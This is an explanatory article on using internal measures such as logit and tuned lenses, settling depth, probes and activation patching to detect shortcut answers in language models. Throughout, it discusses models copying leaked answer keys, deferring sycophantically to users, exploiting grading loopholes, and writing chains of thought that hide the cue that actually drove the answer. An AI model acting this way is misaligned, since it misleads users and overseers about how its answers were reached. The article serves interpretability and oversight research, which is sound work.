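# Can internal signatures of computational effort reveal shortcut answers in language models?

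## What counts as effort, and what counts as a shortcut, in a language model?

A large language model is a neural network that writes text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Many current models write out reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. The people who oversee these models would like to use that text as a record of how the model reached its answer, but sometimes it isn't one. A model can take its answer from a hint in the prompt, or from an opinion the user has revealed, and still write plausible reasoning. Some researchers therefore examine the network's internal states to see how early the answer is present, since an answer that took little work should be available early. This reasoning is sensible, but "work" and "early" have no obvious meaning inside a neural network.

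### From prompt to next token

Almost all of these models are transformers. Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, describe the design as a series of additions to a running vector. The model turns each token of the prompt into a vector, a list of numbers usually thousands long, which then goes up through a stack of layers (36 of them in GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI). In each layer an attention block gives weights to the vectors of the tokens so far and brings in information from them. A feed-forward block then does further processing at its own position. Neither block overwrites anything. Both add their output to the running vector, the residual stream, so that the state after layer $\ell$ is

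$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \text{attention}_\ell + \text{feed-forward}_\ell$$

After the last layer, $L$, an output layer gives every token in the vocabulary a score, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities that sum to one. *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models* (2026) gives the step as

$$p(\text{next token}) = \text{softmax}(W_U \, \text{LN}(h_L))$$

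where LN is a rescaling step and $W_U$ is the output layer's table of weights. The software picks a token from this distribution, adds it to the text and runs the network again for the next one. Each run through all the layers is one forward pass.

Except in experimental models that can stop partway, every token passes through the same number of layers, whether it is the word "the" or the digit that completes a hard calculation. Attention takes more computation as the text grows, but that increase depends on the length of the text, not the difficulty of the token. Since raw computation per token doesn't track difficulty, "effort" has to mean either how late in the layers the prediction stops changing or how much written reasoning the answer needs.

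### Depth and position

In *Think Deep, Not Just Long*, Chen, Peng and colleagues (2026) measure effort by layer depth. Layers only add to the residual stream, so an intermediate vector has the same form as the final one. Researchers can therefore feed it to the output layer to see which token it would favour, a technique called the "logit lens". Chen and colleagues record the layer at which this intermediate prediction comes close to the final one, and they count a token as taking more effort if it settles only in the last layers. In their example, GPT-OSS-120B answers a graduate-level science question. Words such as "and" and "is" often settled in shallow layers, while the number after an equals sign and the letter of the chosen option settled in deep ones.

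The other scale is position in the chain of thought. A researcher can cut the chain short and make the model answer at once (early answering), or train a probe, a small classifier, to read the eventual answer from the hidden states. If either method finds the final answer after a tenth of the text, the model did not need the rest to reach it. This measure differs from the length of the text because a model can keep writing long after its answer has stopped changing. Wang, Joshi and colleagues (2025), in *Is It Thinking or Cheating?*, trained one model with access to a loophole and another without, and the length of the written reasoning changed in much the same way in both.

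An answer can settle early on one scale and late on the other. A model forced to answer before it has written anything may get the answer right, but only in its last few layers, which is early in position and late in depth. Another model may work through a problem for a page, write down the result and then repeat it. The repeated token may settle in shallow layers because there is little left to do but copy, although the model needed the whole page to reach the result. Something like this happens in the example from Chen and colleagues, where the answer "13" surfaced in earlier layers once it had appeared in the text. This single response proves little by itself, but it is enough to show that a claim that a model "settled early" needs to specify position or depth.

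### One question, asked three ways

An invented question helps distinguish the terms. A stone takes 2 seconds to fall from a ledge on Earth. Ignoring air resistance, how long would the same fall take on a planet with a quarter of Earth's gravity? The options are (A) 1 second, (B) 2 seconds, (C) 4 seconds and (D) 8 seconds. The time varies with the inverse square root of gravity, so the answer is C. Someone who forgets the square root will choose D.

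The plain version of the prompt contains only the question and its options. In the opinion version, the user adds "I believe the right answer is D". *When Truth Is Overridden* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) used these two prompts on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects. The leaked version includes a metadata tag with an "answer key" field containing D. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) used such a tag as one of six kinds of hint, testing 12 open-weight reasoning models on 498 questions from MMLU and GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science problems.

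In both experiments the cue pointed to a wrong option, because a correct cue would make its effect hard to detect. If the tag reads C, C is correct, and the model answers C, the answer alone doesn't show whether the tag had any effect.

### Guesses, sycophancy and unfaithful reasoning

A guess is an answer the model gives without having recalled or worked out enough to settle the question. On the plain version, a model that cannot do the physics will still pick a letter, and a random pick will be right one time in four. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) compares models to students who guess in an exam because a blank earns nothing, and argues that training and grading both reward guessing. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) points out that two common benchmarks, MMLU-Pro (a harder version of MMLU) and GPQA, have no "I don't know" option.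 This encourages guessing further, so some of the correct answers on them will be lucky.

A model's wording is a poor guide to which answers it is uncertain about. *Wrong with Confidence* (2026) found no hedge in 75.3% of wrong answers, and hedging distinguished right answers from wrong ones with a score of only 0.56, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. *Second Guess* (2026) offers a working test that adds "I don't know" to the list of options, asks the question again, and treats any change of answer as a sign of uncertainty. The test takes little compute but is rough, since an answer might also change because the list has changed.

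Sycophancy means adopting a view because the user or an authority stated it, when the model would otherwise have answered differently. A model that wrongly answers D when the user suggests D has not deferred to the user if it also answers D without the suggestion. *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* (Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues, 2025) therefore counts only questions that the model answers correctly when the prompt is neutral. Wang and colleagues report that, across seven models of similar, fairly small size, answers matched the user's wrong opinion 63.7% of the time on average. This figure overstates sycophancy in the strict sense because it includes questions the models would have got wrong anyway, in some cases with the same answer the user suggested.

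A model is sometimes right to change its answer. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (Shapira, Cheng and Orgad, 2026) treats sycophancy as an excess of a generally useful process, in which models revise their answers when they get new information but give a user's unsupported assertion too much weight. Claude Opus 5 adopted the user's suggestion 21% of the time, and Claude Sonnet 5 did so 78% of the time. When the suggestion came from a source described as trustworthy, the rates were 27% and 98%, and the suggestion was correct on half of the questions. Some of Opus 5's apparent resistance to flattery is therefore a reluctance to change its answer even when the suggestion is right.

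Unfaithful reasoning is a chain of thought that does not reflect what produced the answer. Suppose that on the leaked version the model writes "a quarter of the gravity, so four times as long" and concludes D, without mentioning the tag that determined its answer. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026) sets two requirements that this text may not meet. The steps must be causally relevant, so that replacing one with its negation would change the answer, and the conclusion must depend on them.

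Jia, Benton and Easley (2026), in *Faithfulness as Information Flow*, put the same idea in terms of a prompt $P$, a chain of thought $C$ and an answer $A$. In faithful reasoning the influence runs $P \to C \to A$. In unfaithful reasoning there is also a direct path $P \to A$ that bypasses the text. They set three requirements:

- Sufficiency: someone who reads only the chain has little uncertainty left about the answer, or $H(A \mid C)$ is low.
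- Completeness: given the chain, the prompt adds almost nothing, or $I(P; A \mid C) \approx 0$.
- Necessity: a change to the chain changes the answer.

The faulty physics reasoning above would score well on sufficiency, because anyone who read it would predict D. It might even pass as complete. Only a test of necessity would expose the flaw, and that test requires altering the chain of thought and checking whether the answer changes, which no one can do from the transcript alone.

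Most studies do something easier and check only whether the chain mentions the cue. Even that is hard to score. Among 10,276 cases where a hint had changed the answer, Young found an acknowledgement in 69.7% using one judge model and in 82.6% using a combination of keyword rules and other judges. For hints that cited a professor's opinion, the two methods gave 53.9% and 97.3%. Whether a chain is labelled "unfaithful" therefore depends partly on how it is judged.

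Unfaithful reasoning and shortcuts can also occur separately. A model that writes "the metadata gives D as the key, so D" has taken a shortcut but reported it accurately. If a model instead recalls the answer C and then writes out a derivation it did not need, its written reasoning is unfaithful, but it has not taken a shortcut.

### Removing the cue, or falsifying it

A shortcut answer depends on a cue or loophole rather than on solving the task, so it fails when the cue is removed or altered. *Counterfactual Test-Time Augmentation for Shortcut Removal in Language Models* (Matton, Picard and colleagues, 2026) defines shortcuts more generally as correlations in the training data that may not hold later. A cue can be good evidence and still be a shortcut. For example, an answer key in the metadata of a physics question is good evidence about which letter will be marked correct, but using it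 is a shortcut because the model does not have to work out the physics.

Researchers use a counterfactual test to label individual answers. In *When Confidence Rises Too Early*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) removed the hint and asked again. If the model had been right with the hint but was wrong without it, they called the original reasoning a shortcut. They applied the same logic to loopholes in grading. One of their graders accepted any number divisible by 5 as well as the true answer, so they re-marked the same answer with a grader that accepted only the true one. In their loophole experiments, Wang and colleagues replaced the correct hint with a wrong one, which they describe as stricter than removing it.

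The stone example shows why. Suppose the tag now reads C, the correct answer, and the model copies it even though it could have done the physics. Removing the tag doesn't reveal the copying, because the model then works out C for itself. Removal only tests whether the model can answer without the cue. Falsification tests whether the answer follows the cue, so the copying shows up when the tag is changed to D and the model answers D.

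Removing the tag and replacing it with a false one are both imperfect tests. Without the tag, a model that is guessing will still choose C one time in four and appear to have solved the problem. With a false tag, a model that had solved the problem and found that its answer matched the original tag may follow the false one instead. That failure would show that the cue can override the model's working, but not that it produced the original answer.

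In practice, someone also has to know what the cue is before they can remove it. Nobody knows this in ordinary use, and a signal that uses only the model's own states is attractive mainly because it doesn't require that knowledge.

### Why a shortcut might come early, and what else does

Wang and colleagues based their loophole study on the hypothesis that models exploit a loophole when doing so is easier than the task. To copy D from a tag, the model only has to find the tag and repeat a letter, whereas to reach C it has to recall how fall time depends on gravity, form a ratio and take a square root. The copied answer should therefore be available after less written reasoning, and perhaps in fewer layers, though the argument doesn't establish which layers do the copying.

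Some evidence supports the premise. When the same researchers wrote the hint as a calculation, 3×3+3 instead of 12, models took longer in training to learn to exploit it, and longer still when the calculation had more steps, though all of them eventually learned. This shows that models learn easy loopholes faster, but not when the answer becomes available within a single response. *How Does Unfaithful Reasoning Emerge from Autoregressive Training?* (2026) comes closer to showing that. It found that models trained on synthetic arithmetic problems skipped intermediate steps more often when one of the numbers in the prompt gave a direct clue to the solution.

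A model may also answer early because the question is easy or memorised. *Reasoning Theater* (Boppana, Ma and colleagues, 2026) tracked two large reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS-120B, through their chains of thought. On MMLU questions, which mostly call for recall, probes and early answering predicted the final answer with high accuracy from the beginning. On GPQA Diamond, their accuracy started much lower and improved as the reasoning went on. Neither set contained planted hints. Larger models in the DeepSeek-R1 family also reached the answer sooner on the same MMLU questions, probably because they had learned more. A model trained on enough falling-stone problems may likewise reach C at once, and an early answer of that kind is no cause for concern.

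Wang and colleagues acknowledge much of this about their own loophole detector. If a model can solve a task in one forward pass, or guess the answer from the options, they expect its chain of thought to be after-the-fact justification whether or not there is a loophole. They also saw models rely less on the chain of thought after training on multiple-choice questions. Overthinking, where a model keeps writing after it has the right answer, would raise their score as well. For mathematics, both they and Zhang and colleagues kept to hard problems, where recall is less likely to help. That makes copied answers easier to spot, but their comparisons therefore do little to test recall as a rival explanation. A harder test would compare the model that copies D from the tag with one that remembers C.

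## How is the layer at which a model settles on a token measured?

To compare the depth of copied and remembered answers, researchers need a rule that assigns each token a layer. The rule converts every intermediate state into a prediction and specifies how close that prediction must be to the final one. Published studies do both in several ways, so the same token can be shallow under one rule and deep under another.

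### Reading a prediction partway up

For the state after layer $\ell$, the logit lens, which dates from 2020, gives the prediction

$$p_\ell = \text{softmax}(W_U \, \text{LN}(h_\ell))$$

At the last layer this is simply the model's output. At an earlier one it is the prediction the model would make if the remaining layers added nothing. Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, make this explicit by writing the final state as

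$$h_L = h_\ell + \sum_{j=\ell+1}^{L} F_j(h_{j-1})$$

where $F_j$ is whatever layer $j$ adds. The logit lens sets the whole sum to zero. It needs no training, and it works on any model whose weights are available. On the stone question, the readings just before the answer letter might favour "the" after layer 4, D after layer 20, and C from layer 29 to the end.

### Why the early readings go wrong

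Setting the sum to zero can do harm because the later layers' additions often don't average out to zero. The later layers can learn to add roughly the same vector every time. An early state lacks that vector, but the output layer was trained on states that include it.

Intermediate states are also hard to read because their coordinates can differ from those of the final state, the only one that has to suit the output layer. Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026), in *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*, explain that each earlier layer may store a concept along whatever direction is convenient for the next computation, and that later layers can still rotate, amplify or mix it. Belrose and colleagues found that hidden-state statistics differ more between layers that are further apart. A few dimensions with very high variance, unevenly spread across the layers, can also distort the readings.

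The errors can be large. In GPT-Neo-2.7B, an open model from 2021, the logit lens gave no interpretable predictions before layer 21. It was also biased toward some tokens regardless of the text. Averaged over many positions, its predictions at most layers differed from the model's final output by 4 to 5 bits. For comparison, the final outputs of a small and a large Pythia model differed by 0.0068 bits on the same measure. In BLOOM and OPT-125M, the top-ranked token in more than half the layers was often the latest input token.

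A late settling depth from the logit lens could therefore mean either that the model was still computing the answer or that the answer was already present in a form the output layer couldn't decode.

### Correcting the lens

The tuned lens, which Belrose and colleagues introduced to fix this, learns a correction for each layer and then applies the same output layer as before:

$$q_\ell = \text{softmax}(W_U \, \text{LN}(A_\ell h_\ell + b_\ell))$$

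The vector $b_\ell$ stands in for the missing additions, and the matrix $A_\ell$ converts the layer's coordinates into those of the final layer. The model itself stays frozen. Training adjusts only $A_\ell$ and $b_\ell$, to minimise

$$\mathbb{E}\big[D_{KL}(p_L \,\|\, q_\ell)\big], \qquad D_{KL}(p \,\|\, q) = \sum_v p(v)\log\frac{p(v)}{q(v)}$$

over a large sample of text. This quantity, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is zero when the two distributions match, and it grows when $q$ gives too little probability to tokens that $p$ favours. The target is the model's own final output, mistakes included, so the correction has no incentive to learn the right answers for itself.

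Belrose and colleagues also checked whether the tuned lens depends on the same features as the model. They erased the directions in the hidden state that most affected the lens, one at a time, and measured how much each erasure changed the model's output. At one layer of Pythia-410M, the effects on the lens and on the model's output had a rank correlation of 0.89.

The choice of lens can reverse a finding. The same researchers asked whether examples that Pythia-12B learned late in training also settled late in its layers. On QQP, a set of question pairs, some of which are paraphrases, the correlation was 0.585 with the tuned lens and −0.340 with the logit lens. *Training, Reading, and Editing Legible Transformers* (2026) gives a smaller-scale example, in which a model completes a "best of times" prompt with "worst". Switching to the tuned lens made the computation behind that word visible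 six layers earlier, although "worst" itself ranked first only in the last few layers.

The tuned lens can also read answers too early. It is trained to predict the model's final output by any means, so its correction may learn that a certain kind of state usually leads to a certain answer, even where the model has not yet worked that answer out. Petrowitsch and colleagues report the criticism that the tuned lens tends to skip ahead to the final answer on prompts that need an unstated intermediate step. This is a serious fault in a tool for finding early answers, because it could make worked-out answers look like copied ones.

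The criticism comes from the developers of an alternative, the Jacobian lens, which Anthropic researchers describe in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. They replace the trained correction with a matrix $J_\ell$, the average effect that a small change to the state at layer $\ell$ has on the final states at that position and later ones:

$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}_{t,\,t' \ge t,\,\text{prompt}}\left[\frac{\partial h_{L,t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right], \qquad \text{lens}(h_\ell) = \text{softmax}(W_U \, \text{LN}(J_\ell h_\ell))$$

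The Jacobian lens does not fit $J_\ell$ to the model's final prediction, so it is not trained to produce that prediction from earlier layers. But the average also covers later positions, so the readings include words the model may write later. The lens is therefore better for finding intermediate concepts than for identifying the layer at which the model settles on the next token.

### From a row of predictions to one number

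Chen and colleagues use the uncorrected logit lens. Their formula even leaves out the rescaling step LN, which other versions keep. For each generated token, they compare the prediction after every layer with the final one using the Jensen–Shannon divergence:

$$D_\ell = H\!\left(\frac{p_L + p_\ell}{2}\right) - \frac{1}{2}H(p_L) - \frac{1}{2}H(p_\ell)$$

Here $H$ is entropy, a measure of how spread out a distribution is. The divergence is zero when the two predictions are identical and largest when they have no token in common. *Beyond Entropy* (2026) gives the maximum as $\log 2$, which is 1 bit, or about 0.693 with natural logarithms. Unlike the Kullback–Leibler divergence, this divergence has the same value whichever distribution comes first.

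The next step finds the settling depth $c$. Chen and colleagues keep a running minimum of the divergence and take the first layer at which it is no higher than a threshold $g$, which they set at 0.5:

$$\bar{D}_\ell = \min_{j \le \ell} D_j, \qquad c = \min\{\ell : \bar{D}_\ell \le g\}$$

They don't give the unit of divergence, but it is probably bits, because they also tried a threshold of 0.75. With natural logarithms, the divergence can never exceed 0.75, so every token would have settled at layer 1.

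A threshold of half a bit is loose. Suppose the final layer is certain of C. If an earlier layer gives C 30% and D 70%, the divergence is 0.49 bits, so the token counts as settled at that layer even though D is more than twice as likely as C.

Finally, a depth fraction $\rho = 0.85$ marks off the deep layers. A token is "deep-thinking" if it settles at layer $\lceil \rho L \rceil$ or later, where the brackets mean rounding up. In GPT-OSS-120B, with its 36 layers, that leaves the last six, starting at layer 31. The deep-thinking ratio (DTR) of a response with $T$ tokens is the share of them that settle there:

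$$\text{DTR} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \mathbb{1}\big[c_t \ge \lceil \rho L \rceil\big]$$

One of the model's responses to a competition problem ran to 3,725 tokens with a DTR of 19.0%, which makes about 700 deep-thinking tokens.

Raising either $g$ or $\rho$ lowers the ratio, because a higher $g$ lets tokens settle sooner and a higher $\rho$ means fewer layers count as deep. Chen and colleagues say that a lower $\rho$ reduces the ratio, but their formula doesn't allow that.

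### Reaching the threshold, or staying below it

Suppose a model has ten layers and one of its tokens has these divergences, in bits:

| Layer | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Divergence | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.45 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.55 | 0.3 | 0 |
| Lowest so far | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.3 | 0 |

The divergence first drops below 0.5 at layer 5, so the settling depth is 5. It climbs back to 0.7 by layer 7, but the settling depth stays at 5 because a running minimum never rises. The deep layers begin at $\lceil 0.85 \times 10 \rceil = 9$, so the token doesn't count as deep-thinking.

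Chen and colleagues say the running minimum is there "to enforce a strict notion of settling", but it has no such effect. The first layer at which the running minimum reaches the threshold is always the first layer at which the divergence itself does. Requiring the prediction to stay settled takes the largest divergence from a layer onwards:

$$c_{\text{stay}} = \min\{\ell : \max_{j \ge \ell} D_j \le g\}$$

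Layer 8 is still at 0.55, while layers 9 and 10 are both below the threshold, so this rule gives layer 9 as the settling layer. The same token now counts as deep-thinking.

Several other studies use a stay-settled rule, although they apply it to the top-ranked token instead of the whole distribution. Lioubashevski, Schlank and colleagues (2024), in *Looking Beyond The Top-1*, define the "saturation layer" as the one after which the top token never changes. Belrose and colleagues call much the same thing "prediction depth". Hu (2026), in *Dancing Tokens on the Vocabulary Network from LLM Generation*, writes the rule as

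$$\ell^* = \min\{\ell : \hat{v}_{\ell'} = \hat{v}_L \ \text{for all} \ \ell' \ge \ell\}$$

where $\hat{v}_\ell$ is the top token after layer $\ell$. Using this rule with the logit lens, Hu found that 85% of the tokens from GPT-OSS-20B settled in the last quarter of its layers. That is a long way from the 19% DTR of the response from its larger sibling. The models, the prompts and the share of layers counted as deep all differ, so the gap can't be put down to the settling rule alone, but a figure for "deep" tokens means little without its definition.

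Gupta, Yeung and colleagues (2026), in *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?*, recorded the first layer at which the final token's rank crossed a threshold, because they wanted to know the minimum computation a token needed. They got qualitatively similar results when they used the last crossing instead, so the choice of rule may matter little for averages over many tokens.

The choice between the two rules matters more for single answers. The rules disagree only when a prediction comes close to the final one, moves away and comes back. If a model leans towards C halfway up, then towards D, and ends on C, the first-crossing rule records the early approach and misses the change of direction. Under the stay-settled rule, one small change in the prediction near the top can make an easy token look deep. The stay-settled layer is never earlier than the first-crossing layer, so the stay-settled rule gives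 a DTR at least as high. Reporting both figures would show how many tokens have predictions that move away and come back.

### What a settling depth leaves open

All of these rules compare the model's intermediate predictions with its own final prediction, so settling depth doesn't show whether the answer is right. On the stone question, D can settle as early or as late as C. The final prediction doesn't have to be confident either. If the model ends up split evenly among the four letters, and an intermediate layer is already split the same way, the token counts as settled even though the model favors none of them. The software then draws one letter at random, and the divergence is the same whichever one it draws.

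Early agreement can also be a coincidence. Gupta and colleagues applied the tuned lens to Pythia-6.9B and found that the ten most common tokens made up more than 75% of the top predictions after the first layer, but only about a third of the final ones. Later layers changed roughly 80% of those early predictions. A word like "the" may therefore settle early partly because it is the default guess and happens to be right. On multiple-choice questions, the middle layers showed some bias towards option A, so an answer of A might look settled before the model had compared the options, while an answer of C that took the same work would look settled later.

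The DTR is also limited as a way to detect shortcuts because it averages over every token in the response, while the question is usually about only the answer letter. A model that copied D from a tag could still write a page of algebra with many late-settling numbers, which would raise its DTR.

A logit lens reading also does not show what the model does with the information. *PatchLens* (2026) points out that later layers may overwrite a token that ranks first at layer 10, and that information the model relies on may never appear among the top tokens. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) calls the logit lens correlational rather than causal. For example, if a model is asked how many chambers there are in the organ that pumps blood, it may represent "heart" in its middle layers before reaching "four". The settling depth for "four" does not reveal this step, because "heart" is neither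 in the question nor the next token. A user's opinion may go undetected in the same way.

### Probes and activation patching

A probe can look for information that has no obvious place in the next-token prediction. Its target need not be the eventual answer: Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, notes that researchers have used probes on a wide variety of models and properties. In its simplest form a probe computes

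$$P(\text{property} \mid h_\ell) = \sigma(w \cdot h_\ell + b)$$

where $\sigma$ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1, and training chooses $w$ and $b$. For the leaked version of the stone question, the property might be "the tag names option D". If the probe is accurate on new prompts, the hidden state contains that information in an accessible form. But the model may never use it. A probe could detect the tag equally well in a model that ignored the tag and did the physics.

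Another concern, described in *On the data requirements of probing* (2022), is that a large classifier can "learn the task", so that its accuracy reflects its own ability and not what the model had represented. Researchers usually keep probes small for this reason, and they add controls. Lioubashevski and colleagues trained a simple classifier to tell from a hidden state how many of the top-ranked tokens had already settled. It was right 91.4% of the time on GPT2-XL, against 20.6% on random vectors with the same mean and variance, where chance was 20%. On an untrained copy of the network with random weights, however, the classifier still reached 86.1%, where chance was 33.3%. This makes claims about reasoning harder to support, because some of the regularity in how predictions settle evidently comes from the architecture rather than training.

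Activation patching tests causes directly. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, describe it as overwriting some of a model's internal activations with ones saved from a run on a different input, then observing the effect on the output. For the stone question it would take three runs:

1. Run the leaked version, with the tag naming D, and save the state after layer 20 at the position just before the answer. The model answers D.
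2. Run the plain version. The model answers C.
3. Run the plain version again, but replace the state after layer 20 with the saved one.

If the third run answers D, the saved state was enough to change the answer. An answer of C would not rule out the tag's influence, because at layer 20 that influence may still be at the tag's own position, before a later attention block copies it to the position being swapped. Repeating the swap at every layer would show where the copied state begins to determine the answer, which is a causal counterpart to settling depth. The saved state also contains everything else the model had gathered at that position, so the two prompts should differ only in the letter the tag names if the test is to isolate the tag's effect.

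Lioubashevski and colleagues applied this kind of intervention to settling. GPT2-XL predicted the same word, "artist", at two positions in a text, but settled on it at layer 25 in one and layer 40 in the other. When they injected a settled state into the slower run at layer 26, the prediction settled there, and the final word did not change. This supports treating settling as a real internal event, at least in that model, though it doesn't explain why one position settled fifteen layers sooner.

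Gupta and colleagues used patching to check the tuned lens. According to the lens, Pythia-6.9B handles a multiple-choice question in two stages, first moving the permitted answers to the top of the ranking and then choosing among them. They took the state from a run on a sentiment task, where the permitted answers are "positive" and "negative", and copied it into a run on an MMLU question at the same layer. When they did this in an early layer, the model still answered with one of the letters A to D. When they did this past a certain depth, it answered "positive" or "negative" instead, and that depth closely matched the lens's estimate. This is good evidence that the lens had found the point at which the list of options becomes fixed. The experiment did not test how the model picks one option from the list.

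## What do early-exit and adaptive-depth models reveal about the computation an answer needs?

Researchers measure settling depth by comparing predictions across the layers of a complete forward pass. Early exit instead stops the pass at an intermediate layer and uses that layer's prediction. Engineers developed it to make models faster, but it is also a practical test of settling depth. If the answer needed the later layers' computation, skipping them should make the output worse.

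### Stopping when the prediction looks safe

Schuster, Fisch and colleagues (2022), in *Confident Adaptive Language Modeling*, use this procedure for each new token:

1. Run the next layer and compute a confidence score between 0 and 1.
2. If the score reaches a threshold, apply the output layer, choose the top-ranked token and skip the remaining layers.
3. Otherwise return to step 1. After the last layer, choose the top-ranked token whatever the score.

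"Confident Adaptive Language Modeling" compared three confidence scores. The first was the gap between the probabilities of the two most likely tokens. The second was the cosine similarity between the states after two successive layers, on the assumption that a state that has stopped changing needs no further computation. The third came from a small classifier trained to predict whether the current top token would match the final one. The probability gap generally let the model skip the most layers.

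They also built an oracle to measure how many layers a perfect exit rule could save. The oracle knows the full model's prediction and exits at the first layer with the same top token. Their model was an 8-layer version of T5, which has one stack of layers for reading the input and another for writing the output. On news summaries, the oracle used an average of 1.53 of the 8 writing layers, and the summaries scored 38.24 for overlap with reference summaries, against 38.32 at full depth. With the probability gap and a fairly loose tolerance for changes in the text, the model used 2.62 layers, so the full model's token was often ranked first before the gap was large enough to trigger an exit.

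These figures understate the computation the answers took. The encoder had already processed the whole article before the count began, and the researchers had trained every decoder layer to predict the next token.

They used sample prompts to choose the lowest threshold that kept the output within a set tolerance with 95% confidence. One version of this guarantee covers only agreement with the full model, so a wrong answer passes if the full model would also have given it.

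### Networks that learn when to halt

In an older approach, the network learns its own stopping rule. Graves (2016), in *Adaptive Computation Time for Recurrent Neural Networks*, let a network apply the same step to an input repeatedly. After step $n$, a halting unit outputs a number $h_n$ between 0 and 1. The network stops at the first step $N$ where these numbers add up to at least 0.99, and its output is an average over the steps, with the halting values as weights. The training loss includes a charge for time:

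$$\hat{\mathcal{L}} = \mathcal{L} + \tau \sum_t (N_t + R_t)$$

Here $t$ indexes the inputs in a sequence, $\mathcal{L}$ is the prediction error, $R_t$ is the weight left over for the last step, and $\tau$ sets the penalty for each step. Without this penalty, a network tends to compute for as long as it can. The number of steps a penalized network takes depends on $\tau$ as well as on the problem, and Graves found the networks quite sensitive to $\tau$.

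Graves also tried penalizing the expected number of steps. The networks learned to put most of the halting probability on the first step but continued computing, and they made the last step's vectors large enough to dominate the average. The expected number of steps therefore understated how much computation the networks did.

*Depth-Adaptive Transformer* (2019) applied the idea to translation, with a separate output classifier after each of six blocks of layers. It reports a score of 34.1 on BLEU, a measure of overlap with reference translations, when every token exited after the first block, and 36.2 when every token used all six. *Faster Depth-Adaptive Transformers* (2020) dropped the halting unit and estimated each word's depth in advance, using two methods that differed in which words they treated as easy. On a film review, one method tended to give fewer layers to opinion words such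 as "thriller", while the other tended to give fewer to common words such as "and".

Banino, Balaguer and Blundell (2021), in *PonderNet*, treated halting as a matter of probability. If $\lambda_n$ is the chance of stopping at step $n$ given that the network has not stopped before, the overall chance of stopping there is

$$p_n = \lambda_n \prod_{j<n}(1-\lambda_j)$$

and the training loss is

$$\sum_n p_n \mathcal{L}_n + \beta \, D_{KL}(p \,\|\, p_{\text{prior}})$$

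The second term replaces the direct penalty on computation time. It pulls the network towards a preset distribution of stopping times and keeps some probability on every step, so the network keeps trying different depths. The network used about 3 steps when the task was to determine whether a list held an odd number of ones. It used about 5 in another experiment, where the test lists were harder than those in training.

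Learned halting doesn't always produce this desirable pattern. *Stabilizing Extrapolation in Looped Transformers via Learned Stochastic Stopping* (2026) found that a PonderNet-style rule for binary addition often collapsed to stopping at almost the same step every time.

### How much can current models skip?

Wei, Du and colleagues (2026), in *The Diminishing Returns of Early-Exit Decoding in Modern LLMs*, tested whether recent models still have layers that can be skipped. Their oracle runs the full forward pass and applies the output layer to every intermediate state, which gives each layer's scores for the whole vocabulary. It then selects the first layer where the cosine similarity between these scores and the final scores is above a threshold. For each model, they searched for the threshold that skipped the most layers while lowering accuracy by at most 5 percentage points. They used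 100 questions from MMLU and 100 from GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems.

| Model | MMLU accuracy, full depth | MMLU accuracy, early exit | Layers skipped, MMLU | Layers skipped, GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama2-7B | 41% | 38% | 4.69% | 2.13% |
| Llama3-8B | 54% | 52% | 0.18% | 0.04% |
| Llama4-Scout | 76% | 73% | 0.32% | 0.18% |
| Qwen2-7B | 24% | 24% | 0.00% | 0.00% |
| Qwen3-8B | 41% | 39% | 0.10% | 0.62% |
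| GPT-OSS-20B | 74% | 69% | 7.26% | 4.48% |

Even the larger figures are small. Llama2-7B skipped about 1.5 of its 32 layers per token, and Llama3-8B skipped about a twentieth of one layer. This drop fits the title's claim that returns are diminishing. A series of Pythia-12B checkpoints also fits the claim, because the middle layers became less like the final layer as training went on.

GPT-OSS-20B complicates that trend because it is one of the newest models in the group and skipped the most. It is a mixture-of-experts model, which activates only some of its feed-forward blocks for each token. Wei and colleagues concluded from a comparison of two Qwen3 models that this design generally suits early exit less well than the standard one, but GPT-OSS-20B is an exception. Each test had 100 questions, so the accuracy losses in the table amount to five questions or fewer.

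Schuster and colleagues trained T5's layers for early exit, while Wei and colleagues tested most of these models as released. The studies also used different oracles, one requiring only the top token to match and the other a close match across the whole vocabulary. The fall from T5 to Llama3 therefore doesn't simply show that models came to use their depth better.

### Early by one measure, late by another

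Hu's measure ranks the models in nearly the reverse order. GPT-OSS-20B, which had the most layers to spare by the other measure, settled latest by this one. Across nine prompts, the top-ranked prediction settled only in the last quarter of the layers for 85% of its tokens, the highest share among six open models. The lowest share was 33%, in Llama-3.1-8B.

For example, suppose that on the stone question the final layer gives A and B a score of 5 each, C a score of 10 and D a score of 9.5. An earlier layer gives C 9.5 and D 10, with A and B unchanged. The cosine similarity between the two sets of scores is 0.999, well above the 0.96 at which GPT-OSS-20B could exit on MMLU, but the earlier layer still ranks D first. The answer hasn't settled by Hu's rule, but it has by the rule of Chen and colleagues, because the Jensen–Shannon divergence is only about 0.04 bits.

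GPT-OSS-20B has a vocabulary of 201,088 tokens. Nearly all of them are irrelevant at any given point, but their scores can still dominate the cosine similarity. Adding the same number to every score can also raise the similarity, even though it leaves the probabilities unchanged.

Wei and colleagues saw a related pattern in GPT-OSS-20B. The cosine similarity of its scores stayed high across layers, while the overlap between its top ten tokens and the final top ten fluctuated. They concluded that the model gets its probabilities roughly right early and then reorders close competitors. The reordering fits Hu's result, but the claim about probabilities is weaker because cosine similarity doesn't measure them. Hu did compare probabilities in GPT-OSS-20B and found that their divergence from the final distribution fell gradually with depth.

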